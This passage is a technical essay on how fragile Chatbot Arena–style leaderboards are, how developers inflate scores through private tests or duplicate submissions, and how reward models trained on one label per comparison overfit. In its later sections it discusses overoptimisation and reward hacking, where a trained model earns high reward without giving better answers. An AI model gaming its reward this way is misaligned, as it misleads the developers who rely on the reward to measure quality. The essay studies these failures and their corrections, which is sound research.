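With about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a laptop. The exact refit confirms that every reported swap is real. However, step 2 considers votes one at a time, so the search can miss votes that matter only in combination. The counts are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of votes needed for a swap.

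| Data | Judge | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages and apps) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
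| MT-bench (80 prepared questions) | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Professional tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |

Removing a small number of votes also changed lower places on Chatbot Arena. Removing one vote that Gemini Pro had won against Mixtral changed the top ten, because the two models swapped tenth and eleventh place. Changing the top five required removing three votes, and changing the top three required removing 29.

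### Why a loss to a weak model weighs so much

The fitted score makes a model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Removing a vote takes its result y (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) out of the actual wins and its predicted chance P out of the predicted ones. The score then has to move until the two totals match again. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, the move is approximately

change in score ≈ (P − y) / Σ P(1 − P)

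where the sum runs over all the model's votes. (The formula in Huang and colleagues' appendix has an extra factor of P(1 − P) for the removed vote, but the general expression they start from does not.)

Suppose a model has 2,000 votes, half of them against equals and half against weak models that it should beat 90% of the time. The sum is 1,000 × 0.25 + 1,000 × 0.09 = 340, and removing one vote has these effects:

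| Vote removed | P − y | Change in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Win against a weak model | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Win against an equal | −0.5 | −0.26 |
| Loss to an equal | 0.5 | +0.26 |
| Loss to a weak model | 0.9 | +0.46 |

An unexpected loss therefore counts nine times as much as an expected win over the same opponent, but removing two such losses raises the score by less than one point. The 95% margin for this record is ±18 points, so two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are practically tied. A penalty would not help, since one with v = 1 would only change the 340 to 341.

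GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview swapped places at the top of Chatbot Arena when two votes were removed. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which model was originally first, but both votes were losses by one of them to a much weaker model. In one, a visitor asked how to package Python code for installation and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer, which broke off mid-word. In the other, a student asked for C++ project ideas and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's list, which was mostly general AI projects. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and both times it predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's.

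The Bradley–Terry fit uses only the opponent and the result, so removing any other losses to the same two opponents would have had the same effect. The ranking's fragility is therefore not specific to these two visitors. A search for the most damaging losses will also tend to find surprising votes, whether or not careless voting is common.

### Worst cases and near ties

An obvious objection to this test is that worst-case removal is not random error. No ordinary accident removes exactly the two votes that count most against one model, and we should expect nearly tied models to swap places after a tiny change.

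Huang and colleagues agree that the two kinds of error differ, and they measured the difference. They removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials, and the leader stayed first in 77 of them. When they removed only 0.1%, the leader stayed first in 97. Removing a random 1% never changed the leader in any of the other data sets.

They argue that bootstrap intervals and vote removal are both useful because they measure different things. Bootstrap intervals assume that the votes are independent draws from one population, which may not hold if the same people vote repeatedly or one kind of user is overrepresented. Removing votes requires no such assumption and shows whether a conclusion depends on a very small part of the data.

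They also tested what happens when the leader has no close rival. After they removed every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 more votes to change the leader. After they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63. They call the ranking "still remarkably sensitive", since 63 votes are only 0.1% of the data.

That percentage exaggerates the problem. In the Chatbot Arena tests, every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that swapped, so the count is better compared with those models' own votes. In the example with 2,000 votes, closing a gap of 18 points, the full 95% margin, would require removing about 40 losses to weak models. That is 2% of the model's votes, but only 0.06% of all votes on a board of 64 such models.

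The share of votes needed to close a gap the size of the margin also falls as a model's record grows. With 100 times as many votes, the margin is ten times smaller but each vote has a hundredth of the effect, so closing the gap takes 400 votes, or 0.2% of the record. On Arena's text board in late November 2026, the leader had about 4,300 votes and was seven points ahead. If its opponents were about as strong as it was, removing about 86 of its wins would close the gap. Those wins are 2% of its own votes and about 0.001% of the nine million on the board.

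The number of votes removed is therefore more informative than the percentage, as long as the models have similar numbers of votes. By this measure, MT-bench really is more stable than Chatbot Arena. Changing its leader took 92 removals instead of two, even though its models have fewer votes on average (about 1,100 each, compared with 1,800). Huang and colleagues suggest that its carefully written questions and expert judges may be responsible. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 was much better than the runner-up, Claude-v1, since MT-bench compared only six models. The tennis ranking also passes Huang and colleagues' 1% threshold, but only because six matches are a large share of 278.

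### Rankings that allow for uncertainty

A leaderboard can make its first place less fragile by letting models share it when their confidence intervals overlap. Huang and colleagues repeated their test with this kind of ranking. Changing the group in first place took 29 votes on Chatbot Arena instead of two, and 160 on WebDev Arena instead of 18. On Search Arena it took fewer votes, 25 instead of 61, because the group changes as soon as another model's interval touches the leader's, and a small change can cause that when the intervals are already close.

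Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a stricter test that counted a swap only if the new leader's whole interval was above the old leader's. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the scores alone, though changing at most 5% of votes was still enough in several data sets. They also tested adding votes and reversing results. Reversing three results was enough to change the leader in the Chatbot Arena data, while thirty random changes barely affected the overall order.

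Their removal counts sometimes differ from those of Huang and colleagues. They needed to remove five votes on Chatbot Arena and 179 on WebDev Arena, compared with two and 18. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set, though both teams refitted the scores to check the sets they found. If both teams prepared the votes in the same way, the lower counts are closer to the true minimum. An auditor who had run only the second search on WebDev Arena would have thought first place there was about ten times as secure as it was.

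### Deliberate manipulation

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models to study several ways voters or developers could deliberately distort a ranking. A single method raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining two methods raised one model by 45.

These gains required far more than a few votes. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 extra votes for the voting methods, about a tenth of the data. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the data. The easiest models to move were generally those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data, so Arena's main text board should be much harder to move than its smaller boards. The researchers did not try these methods on a live leaderboard, where bot detection and other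 safeguards might have stopped them.

The same work found that rankings can shift without any manipulation. Including or excluding one family of models moved some of the others by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of votes at random produced only part of this shift. The choice of which models to list acts as another default, because it affects the order of models that have received no new votes.

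Fleisig and colleagues suggest verifying voters' accounts, limiting submissions of similar models, and weighting different groups of questions equally. They also tried giving less weight to wins by models with poor records. With this change, the largest gain from adding irrelevant models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

### The best of several noisy scores

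A developer can also gain from chance without influencing any votes. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants of a model, each gets 100 votes, and it publishes only the one with the highest score. For evenly matched models, each score has a standard error of about 347/√100 ≈ 35 Elo points. The highest of ten draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 53 points too high on average.

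For N equal variants with n votes each, the expected inflation is

c(N) · 347/√n

where c(N) is the average height of the best of N standard normal draws.

| Equal variants tested | c(N) | 100 votes each | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 69 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 78 | 25 | 14 |

More votes reduce the inflation much faster than more variants increase it. Going from ten variants to 50 raises the inflation by less than half, while going from 100 votes to 1,000 cuts it by more than two thirds.

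The error does not have to follow a normal curve. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give a short proof for any distribution. If F(x) is the chance that one score is at most x, the chance that all N independent scores are at most x is F(x)^N. The expected best score then exceeds the expected single score by

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

This is positive whenever there is any randomness, because a number between 0 and 1 shrinks when raised to a higher power. Choosing the best score therefore creates a bias, and the size of that bias depends on how widely the scores vary.

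### Private tests on Arena

To find out how often developers had this opportunity, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

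Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of such testing, but they report it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the true effect was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would fade to zero as new votes arrived. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the researchers drew scores from normal distributions with a variance they chose. Singh and colleagues, however, describe generating battles and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to them.

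For 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula above gives an inflation of 14 points. If a third of the votes are ties, the random error is smaller and the inflation falls to about 12 points, close to Arena's figure. Inflation would reach 50 points with 20 equal variants only if each had as few as about 170 votes, and 100 points with ten only if each had fewer than 30. Luck alone is therefore an implausible explanation for the larger figures when models have thousands of votes.

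Private variants are not usually equal, however, and Arena argues that helping developers to find their best model is a good thing. This is partly right. Let the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, and let the random error in each score have a standard deviation of e. If both follow normal curves, the best of N variants has these expected leads over the family's average:

observed lead = c(N) · √(τ² + e²)

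real lead = c(N) · τ² / √(τ² + e²)

With ten variants and τ = 20 Elo points, this gives:

| Votes per variant | Observed lead | Real lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 15 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 32 | 29 | 3 |

Three quarters of the apparent improvement is luck when each variant gets 100 votes, but most of it is real when each gets 3,000. Even a real lead can be unfair to competitors, because a developer that can test ten variants on Arena's visitors is more likely to find what those visitors like best than a developer that can test only one.

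Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the live site in March 2025, submitting two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped. They did overlap, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, and with such margins two equal models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. The experiment thus shows ordinary noise, but a developer allowed to keep the better score would still have gained four places from it.

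Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so some of the difference was probably real.

New votes do reduce the bias, as Arena says, but how quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose the best of ten equally good variants has 1,000 test votes and starts about 17 points too high. If Arena keeps those votes, the score will still be about six points too high after 2,000 new ones. If Arena discards them, the bias disappears at once, but the score is based on fewer votes. In its reply, Arena promised to mark such scores as provisional, but only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tested ten or fewer could still have published an inflated score without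 the label.

### Submitting the same model more than once

Producers can still gain an advantage by entering extra models when every score is published. Hays and colleagues studied a leaderboard without private tests, where producers want the top model overall or in a narrower category, such as open-weight models. They assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right and that all voters had the same preferences, so only random error could put models in the wrong order.

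Adding an identical copy of a model gives its producer another chance of a lucky score, and it also adds a competitor, which slightly changes every other model's score. Hays and colleagues proved that the first effect outweighs the second, raising the producer's expected benefit, when there are enough models and enough votes per pair. The model must also have a real chance of coming first on a list that matters to its producer, and there must be a real chance that another producer will come first on it.

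If ten producers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them instead submits five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%, even though the model is no better.

The researchers then simulated votes, using Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the true ones. One extra copy raised some models by around eight places on average on the boards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller on the text board, which had more votes per pair, and they mostly disappeared for the very best and worst models, whose scores were further apart.

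Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires producers to rank their own models. The leaderboard fits the scores as usual, then lowers the score of any model that beats one its producer ranked higher. Suppose a producer submits copies A and B and ranks A first. If A scores 1,510 and B scores 1,530, the leaderboard lowers B to 1,510. If A scores 1,530 and B scores 1,510, nothing changes. Either way, the producer's best score is the one A received. The producer has to rank the copies without knowing which will be lucky, so submitting B gives it no second chance at a high score, and the leaderboard does not need to identify the two as copies.

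In the simulations, this removed almost all the benefit of copying. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, unless producers made a great many errors in ranking their own models. But a producer that ranks its models wrongly can keep a better one too low in the overall ranking. A producer might also misrank its models on purpose. If its open-weight model could win the open-weight list, the producer might rank it above a stronger closed model, so that an unlucky score for the closed model could not pull the open-weight one down.

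Hays and colleagues propose two variations to address these problems. One applies the producer's order only where the confidence intervals overlap, so that enough votes can correct a mistake. The other applies it separately within each list, so that a producer has no reason to misrank a model to protect its place on another list. Neither fully solves the problem on a site that continually accepts new models, because a producer could submit a copy, look at its score, and then add another copy ranked above it.

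### Correcting the inflation by shrinkage

Shrinkage can correct a selected score directly if the prior describes how much one developer's variants really differ. Dividing the real lead by the observed lead in the formulas above gives the correction:

corrected lead = observed lead × τ² / (τ² + e²)

For ten variants with 100 votes each and τ = 20, the factor is 0.25, so an observed lead of 62 points shrinks to 15, which is the expected real lead. With 3,000 votes each, the factor is 0.91 and the lead falls only from 32 points to 29. If the variants are identical, τ is zero and the correction removes the lead completely.

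The same factor applies whether the developer tested two variants or 50. Testing more variants makes it more likely that one will get a very high score, but it does not change what a variant's score and number of votes imply about it, as long as the prior is correct.

An ordinary penalty is much too weak to correct for selection among versions of one model. A prior with v = 1 has about the same weight as four votes, so it would reduce the 53-point lead of a lucky variant with 100 votes by only about two points. It is designed for the differences between all the models on a board, which are much larger than those between versions of one model. The prior needs a width of τ instead, and its centre should be the family's average rather than the board's.

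Estimating τ requires the scores of all the variants, including those the developer withdrew. The variance of these scores should be about τ² + e², so subtracting the known error variance, e², gives an estimate of τ². With 100 votes each, e² is about 1,207. If τ is 20, the total variance should be about 1,607, but an estimate from ten variants has a standard error of about 760. Within one standard error, the estimate of τ could range from zero to 34 points, and the corrected lead of a variant with an observed lead of 62 points could range from zero to 30.

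Arena can make this calculation for models tested on its site, but outsiders who see only the published score cannot. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the results of all private tests and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example, to three.

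## Reward models trained on one label per comparison

A developer that publishes the best of ten noisy scores gains partly from luck. Training a language model against a reward model repeats that kind of selection across thousands of answers, and most of their scores depend on a single human label. The process usually has four steps:

1. A person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better answer.
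2. A network scores each answer separately. It is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward r.
3. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).
4. The developer trains another model to write answers with high rewards, or has it write many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

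The loss in step 3 is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of one vote, so rewards are scores on a log-odds scale. Reward training differs from a leaderboard in the number of votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, used a dataset in which most comparisons had only one labeller.

### How far one label pushes

When a pair of responses has one label, its loss is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. This loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite difference minimizes it, just as no finite score best fits the record of an unbeaten newcomer. In reward model training, this problem affects nearly every pair.

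The push does weaken. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, each update is proportional to 1 − σ(d), which is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and 0.007 when d is 5. But it never reaches zero. Suppose every pass through the data raises d by a tenth of this factor:

| Passes | Difference d | Implied chance that people prefer the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 61% |
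| 100 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 99% |

Ten times as much training adds about 2.3 to the reward difference, or 400 Elo points, although the evidence is still one label. The difference grows much faster in real networks because each update changes many weights at once. Doubling the step size has roughly the same effect as doubling the number of passes.

Developers have long stopped training early for this reason. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reports that earlier work found a reward model's loss on new comparisons can get worse after one pass through the data. But one pass is only a rule of thumb. When Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models for *RewardBench 2*, they found that more than one pass can help.

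### Weight decay and network size

Weight decay, a squared penalty on the network's weights, also stops the growth. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) points out that it assumes a normal prior centred at zero for each weight. The prior on the difference between two answers then depends on how differently the network represents them. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, x is the difference between the answers' features, and β is the strength of the penalty, the fitted difference satisfies

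d = (|x|²/β) · (1 − σ(d))

This is the earlier equation for a penalised score with one win in one vote and a prior variance of |x|²/β. With β = 1, two answers at a distance of 1 differ in score by 0.40, and two at a distance of 2 differ by 1.04. The labels are identical, so the larger gap comes only from the representation. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) calls this distance's influence on training a bias.

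The number of features matters too. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in seven pairs out of ten and shorter by the same amount in the other three. A network whose only input is length would learn a reward difference of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 in favour of the longer answer. A larger network could use details specific to each pair to fit all ten labels, pushing every difference towards infinity. Using a small network therefore builds in a much stronger assumption than using a large one, namely that the same few properties matter everywhere.

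A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values makes that assumption explicit by setting most weights to zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) showed that if only k of d features affect people's choices, the best achievable error is proportional to k·log(d/k)/n instead of d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. With 40 relevant features out of 4,096, k·log(d/k) is about 185, so ignoring constant factors, the same accuracy takes about a twentieth as many comparisons. This advantage disappears if people's choices depend a little on every feature.

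### One comparison against a thousand

Zhu and colleagues use three options, here called A, B and C, to show the danger of uneven data. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C.

A should win 73% of the time in both pairs. About 731 wins and 269 losses against B give a fitted difference close to the true value of 1. The single comparison with C gives a fitted difference of plus or minus infinity. C has a 27% chance of winning it, in which case C's fitted reward is infinitely higher than A's. A model trained to maximise the fitted reward would then always choose C and earn a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

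An overrated option does more harm than an underrated one because optimisation favours the options with the highest reward. If C loses its comparison, its reward is also badly wrong, but the model avoids it. With ten options like C, each compared once with A, the chance that at least one gets an infinite lead is 96%. In real preference data, almost every answer is compared only once. However, answers share features, so one answer's label also affects the rewards of others.

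Early stopping helps here. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one step from equal rewards, each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If C won, those differences are 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C, so A is still clearly first. With a step of 0.01 per comparison, the gap between A's and B's rewards is roughly right within a few passes, and C overtakes A after about 60. Stopping between those points gives the right winner, but the training loss doesn't show when C overtakes A.

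Suppose training stops a little too late, with fitted rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and 1.5 for C. The second model starts by choosing each option a third of the time. Its training then multiplies each option's probability by exp(b · reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The constant b measures how hard the developer optimises, which in practice depends on a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

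| Strength b | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.08 |

The true reward rises slightly at first, because the model moves away from B, and then falls as C replaces A. A developer who watched only the fitted reward would see steady improvement. Researchers call this overoptimisation and have observed the same rise and fall when training real language models.

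### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to update the labels as well as the model. Each label y starts at 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Every round then has two steps:

θ ← θ − α · (slope of the loss with the current labels)

y ← (1 − β) · y + β · σ(r(first) − r(second))

θ stands for the reward model's parameters, and α and β are step sizes. The second step moves each label towards the model's own prediction. A pair with many comparisons changes the rewards quickly, before its labels have moved much. A pair with one comparison barely changes them before its label has faded into the prediction.

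If every option has its own reward and both step sizes are small, we can calculate where this ends. The changes in the rewards stay proportional to the changes in the labels, and everything stops when the labels equal the predictions. At that point the rewards satisfy the same equation as a fit with a normal prior on each reward and variance

v = α/(β · n)

where n is the total number of comparisons. In this simple case, then, the method is equivalent to a squared penalty whose strength comes from two step sizes.

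That strength determines which option comes first in the example above. If C won its only comparison, A still comes first when v is below about 0.66, but C does when v is larger. Zhu and colleagues' bandit experiments (simulations with separate options like these) used α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. With 1,001 comparisons, those values give a v of about 0.01. A then beats C by 0.39, but the well-measured gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.80.

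The paper analyzes a simplified version of the method in which all comparisons of a pair share one label. It proves that this version can converge only where both rewards are equal. Training therefore still has to stop after frequent pairs have been learned and before their labels fade, but the stopping rule can be much looser.

In simulations with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons, the standard fit's loss, measured against the true preferences, began to rise during training, while the loss with smoothing kept falling. This was a single random run. Further experiments used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the true reward. Standard training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. When a small language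 model was optimised against the resulting reward model, its true reward fell within a few thousand steps, but with smoothing it kept rising.

These results are encouraging, but the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so they contained random errors but no systematic biases such as a preference for long answers. After each pass, the researchers also went back to the saved version that scored best on separate validation data, which is itself a form of early stopping. β was 0.7 in these runs, so after two updates only 9% of a label came from the original judgment.

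No later study seems to have compared iterative data smoothing with the other corrections described below. A related method has had mixed results. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) trained a reward model on 15% of the human labels, then repeatedly retrained it on its own labels. Accuracy rose at first, but after several rounds more data of the same kind helped little and could even do harm.

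### What other corrections assume

The three options can also be used to compare other corrections. The last column shows how far C ends up ahead of A if C won their only comparison or, for soft labels, if seven of ten people preferred A.

| Correction | Formula | What it assumes | C's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −log σ(d) | Every gap is equally plausible | infinite |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d) | Every label is equally likely to be wrong | 2.20 |
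| Soft label, share p | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | Disagreement means a small gap in quality | −0.85 |
| Bayesian, normal prior, v = 1 | −log σ(d) + Σr²/(2v) | Most rewards are near zero | 0.18 |
| Bayesian, normal prior, v = 0.1 | same | Rewards are closer still to zero | −0.40 |
| Pessimism, one standard error | r − u, with r and u from the fit with v = 1 | An uncertain answer is a worse choice | −0.05 |
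| Ensemble | average or minimum of several networks' r | Networks disagree where they lack data | infinite |
| Centring, weight 0.01 | −log σ(d) + 0.01 · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² | Two answers to a prompt average zero | 2.6 |

**Label smoothing** replaces a target of 100% with, say, 90%, so the best reward difference is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes this setting, for a related training method, as the assumed probability that a label is wrong. Smoothing makes C's reward finite but leaves C in first place, because it applies the same correction to one comparison as to a thousand.

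Label smoothing can still improve predictions. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained a music reward model on machine-made labels and then on human ones. Smoothing in the first stage raised the final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% for musicality and from 71.0% to 74.0% for how well the music matched the request. It also made the result depend less on when training stopped. *GRAM* (2025) used its own version of smoothing on a reward model that writes out its verdict, and reports gains of 2.2 and 1.5 percentage points on two accuracy measures. Ordinary smoothing gained less than one point on each.

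**Pessimism** subtracts an uncertainty term from each answer's fitted reward before choosing one. In the version Zhu and colleagues tested, the term is larger for options with few comparisons. Pessimism fails if the fitted reward is infinite, because subtracting a finite term leaves it infinite. The theoretical guarantee requires bounded rewards, and in their simulations without a bound, pessimism overfitted and overoptimised much like the standard fit. In the table, it puts A ahead only because a prior first made the rewards finite.

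**Ensembles** have a similar weakness. Several networks trained from different random starting points all learn from C's one win and raise its reward, so their agreement doesn't reveal the problem. Ensembles are more useful for answers unlike any in the training data, because the data doesn't force the networks to agree on them, though networks that share a base model can still make the same mistake. A study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, reports in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without giving better answers.

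**Bayesian reward models** fit a distribution instead of a single number and penalise its distance from a prior. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves that such a penalty gives its loss a unique minimum, where the preference probability is below 100%. The form of the prior also matters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the reward from a few factors that cannot be negative. On a difficult test set, this lowered the correlation between reward and answer length from 0.488 to 0.123, and the reward stayed closer to a trusted "gold" reward under strong optimisation.

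**Centring** penalises the sum of the two rewards, so it does not limit the difference between them. Rewards of 5 and 3 incur a penalty of 0.64, while rewards of 50 and −50 incur none. Centring therefore does not prevent divergence when two answers appear in no other pair. In the example, it limits C's reward only because A's comparisons with B constrain A's reward. It also assumes that two terrible answers to one prompt have the same average reward as two excellent answers to another. *BaseReward* (2025) tested penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 on a reward model for text and images, and left the penalty out of its default training.

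### Defaults in a training library

Most of these corrections are off unless someone turns them on. The defaults below come from TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models on preferences, as Hugging Face listed them in August 2026:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 3 |
| Learning rate (step size) | 0.0001, falling to zero during training |
| Weight decay | 0 |
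| Label smoothing | 0 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) | disabled |
| Centring weight | none; 0.01 recommended if used |
| Maximum length of prompt and answer | 1,024 tokens |

With these values, the loss has no minimum at any finite reward difference. The size of the difference therefore depends on the number of passes over the data (three here), the learning rate and the network. The default learning rate is now twice what it was in April 2025, so updating the software can make the same script produce larger reward differences from the same data.

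The length limit removes a pair if either answer is too long, so the reward model's scores for long answers may be based entirely on training with shorter ones. The documentation's sample code for preparing Arena votes also deletes every tie, even though training on ties teaches a reward model to give the two answers similar scores. *SoliReward* (2025) added tied pairs when training a reward model for generated video. The reward model was about as accurate as one trained without ties, but the video generator trained against it performed better.

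### More labels per comparison

The most direct remedy is to ask more people about each comparison. If ten people had compared A with C, the chance of a majority for C would have been about 3%, rather than the 27% chance that a single person picks C. The training target can then be the share p who preferred the first answer, and the best-fitting reward difference is ln(p/(1 − p)). This difference is still infinite when the group is unanimous, and with a true preference of 73%, five people all agree about a fifth of the time.

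In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much this information matters. They took four datasets with several judgments per comparison and trained one reward model on the share of judgments favoring each response and another on the majority's choice. Training on the majority's choice produced larger reward gaps. The table compares the two models on a separate set of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

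| Training data | Target | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | shares | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | majority | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | shares | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | majority | 60.3% | 0.285 |

The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels picked the preferred answer more often than chance, but it was so overconfident that its probabilities were worse than always predicting 50%. On another benchmark, however, majority labels from MultiPref gave higher accuracy than shares (75.9% versus 71.7%).

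The difference was clearer after optimisation. Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to guide a language model with 1 billion parameters, and a larger reward model judged its answers to 500 new prompts. The two targets performed similarly when the language model only had to pick the best of several answers. When training changed the language model itself, the version guided by majority labels quickly got worse and the version guided by shares did not, which accuracy on a test set would not have predicted.

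Both reward models used the same human judgments, so the experiment measured the effect of discarding disagreement, not of having fewer annotators. A single label is noisier than a majority vote, so a reward model trained on single labels would probably do worse still. The final evaluator was also a reward model and may share some of the errors of the models it evaluated.

Shares can't distinguish between an even split where everyone found the answers equally good and one where half the people strongly preferred each answer. Fang and colleagues therefore also tried models that give each answer an average reward r and a spread s. A cautious developer can then rank answers by a low quantile, such as r − 1.28s, which only 10% of people's rewards would fall below. An answer with r = 2 and s = 1 scores 0.72, so it ranks below one with r = 1.5 and s = 0.3, which scores 1.12. Lower quantiles led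 to better answers in their tests. This method penalises answers that divide people, which could make a model bland, and is different from penalising answers with few votes.

### Many rewards fit the same labels

Comparisons alone cannot determine r and s, because doubling both for every answer leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Fang and colleagues solved this by adding rough labels for whether each individual answer passed a lower and a higher quality threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people judge that an answer passes the first and 50% that it passes the second, then r and s must both be 1. In their experiments, other reward models and language models supplied these labels, so the fitted r and s also depend on how those models rate answers.

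The same problem, called partial identifiability, affects ordinary reward models. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no comparison, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. This is harmless when choosing among answers to that prompt, but a developer who keeps all training examples with a reward above 5 would get a different dataset. Similarly, if every preferred answer is both longer and more accurate than the rejected one, a reward for length and a reward for accuracy fit the comparisons equally well. They would rank later answers differently only when the longer one is less accurate.

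Malik and colleagues included a test of whether reward models favour some correct answers over others when the question gives no reason to. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Even models near the top of the overall ranking scored only about 67 to 91 out of 100 on these questions.

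Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose using all the rewards that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily. They call these rewards the feasible set. For each possible decision x, the developer calculates the loss under every reward in the set and chooses

x = the decision whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest

In their example, a learner has to estimate how much Alice prefers one way of driving along a road to another. Her true preference is 0.39. The learner has six pieces of feedback, a demonstration and several comparisons, and the rewards that fit them give preferences from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero,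 the feedback does not establish which way of driving Alice prefers, and a single fitted reward would not have shown this.

This protection has drawbacks. The estimate depends on the two most extreme rewards, even if most of the others agree, so it can be far from the truth when the middle of the range is implausible. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, covers only some kinds of feedback and decisions, and it needs sets of situations and actions small enough to list in full, which a language model's possible texts are not. The number of recorded runs needed to guarantee a given error grows with the fifth power of their length and the inverse square of that error. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and doubling their length takes 32 times as many.

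The method also treats each comparison as a fact about the true reward. If C beat A by chance even though A is better, the feasible set excludes every reward that ranks A above C, including the true one, and the worst-case guarantee no longer applies. Developers could relax the constraints to allow for wrong labels, but they would have to decide how often labels are wrong, which they cannot estimate from a single label per comparison.

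## The base model and the reference model as priors

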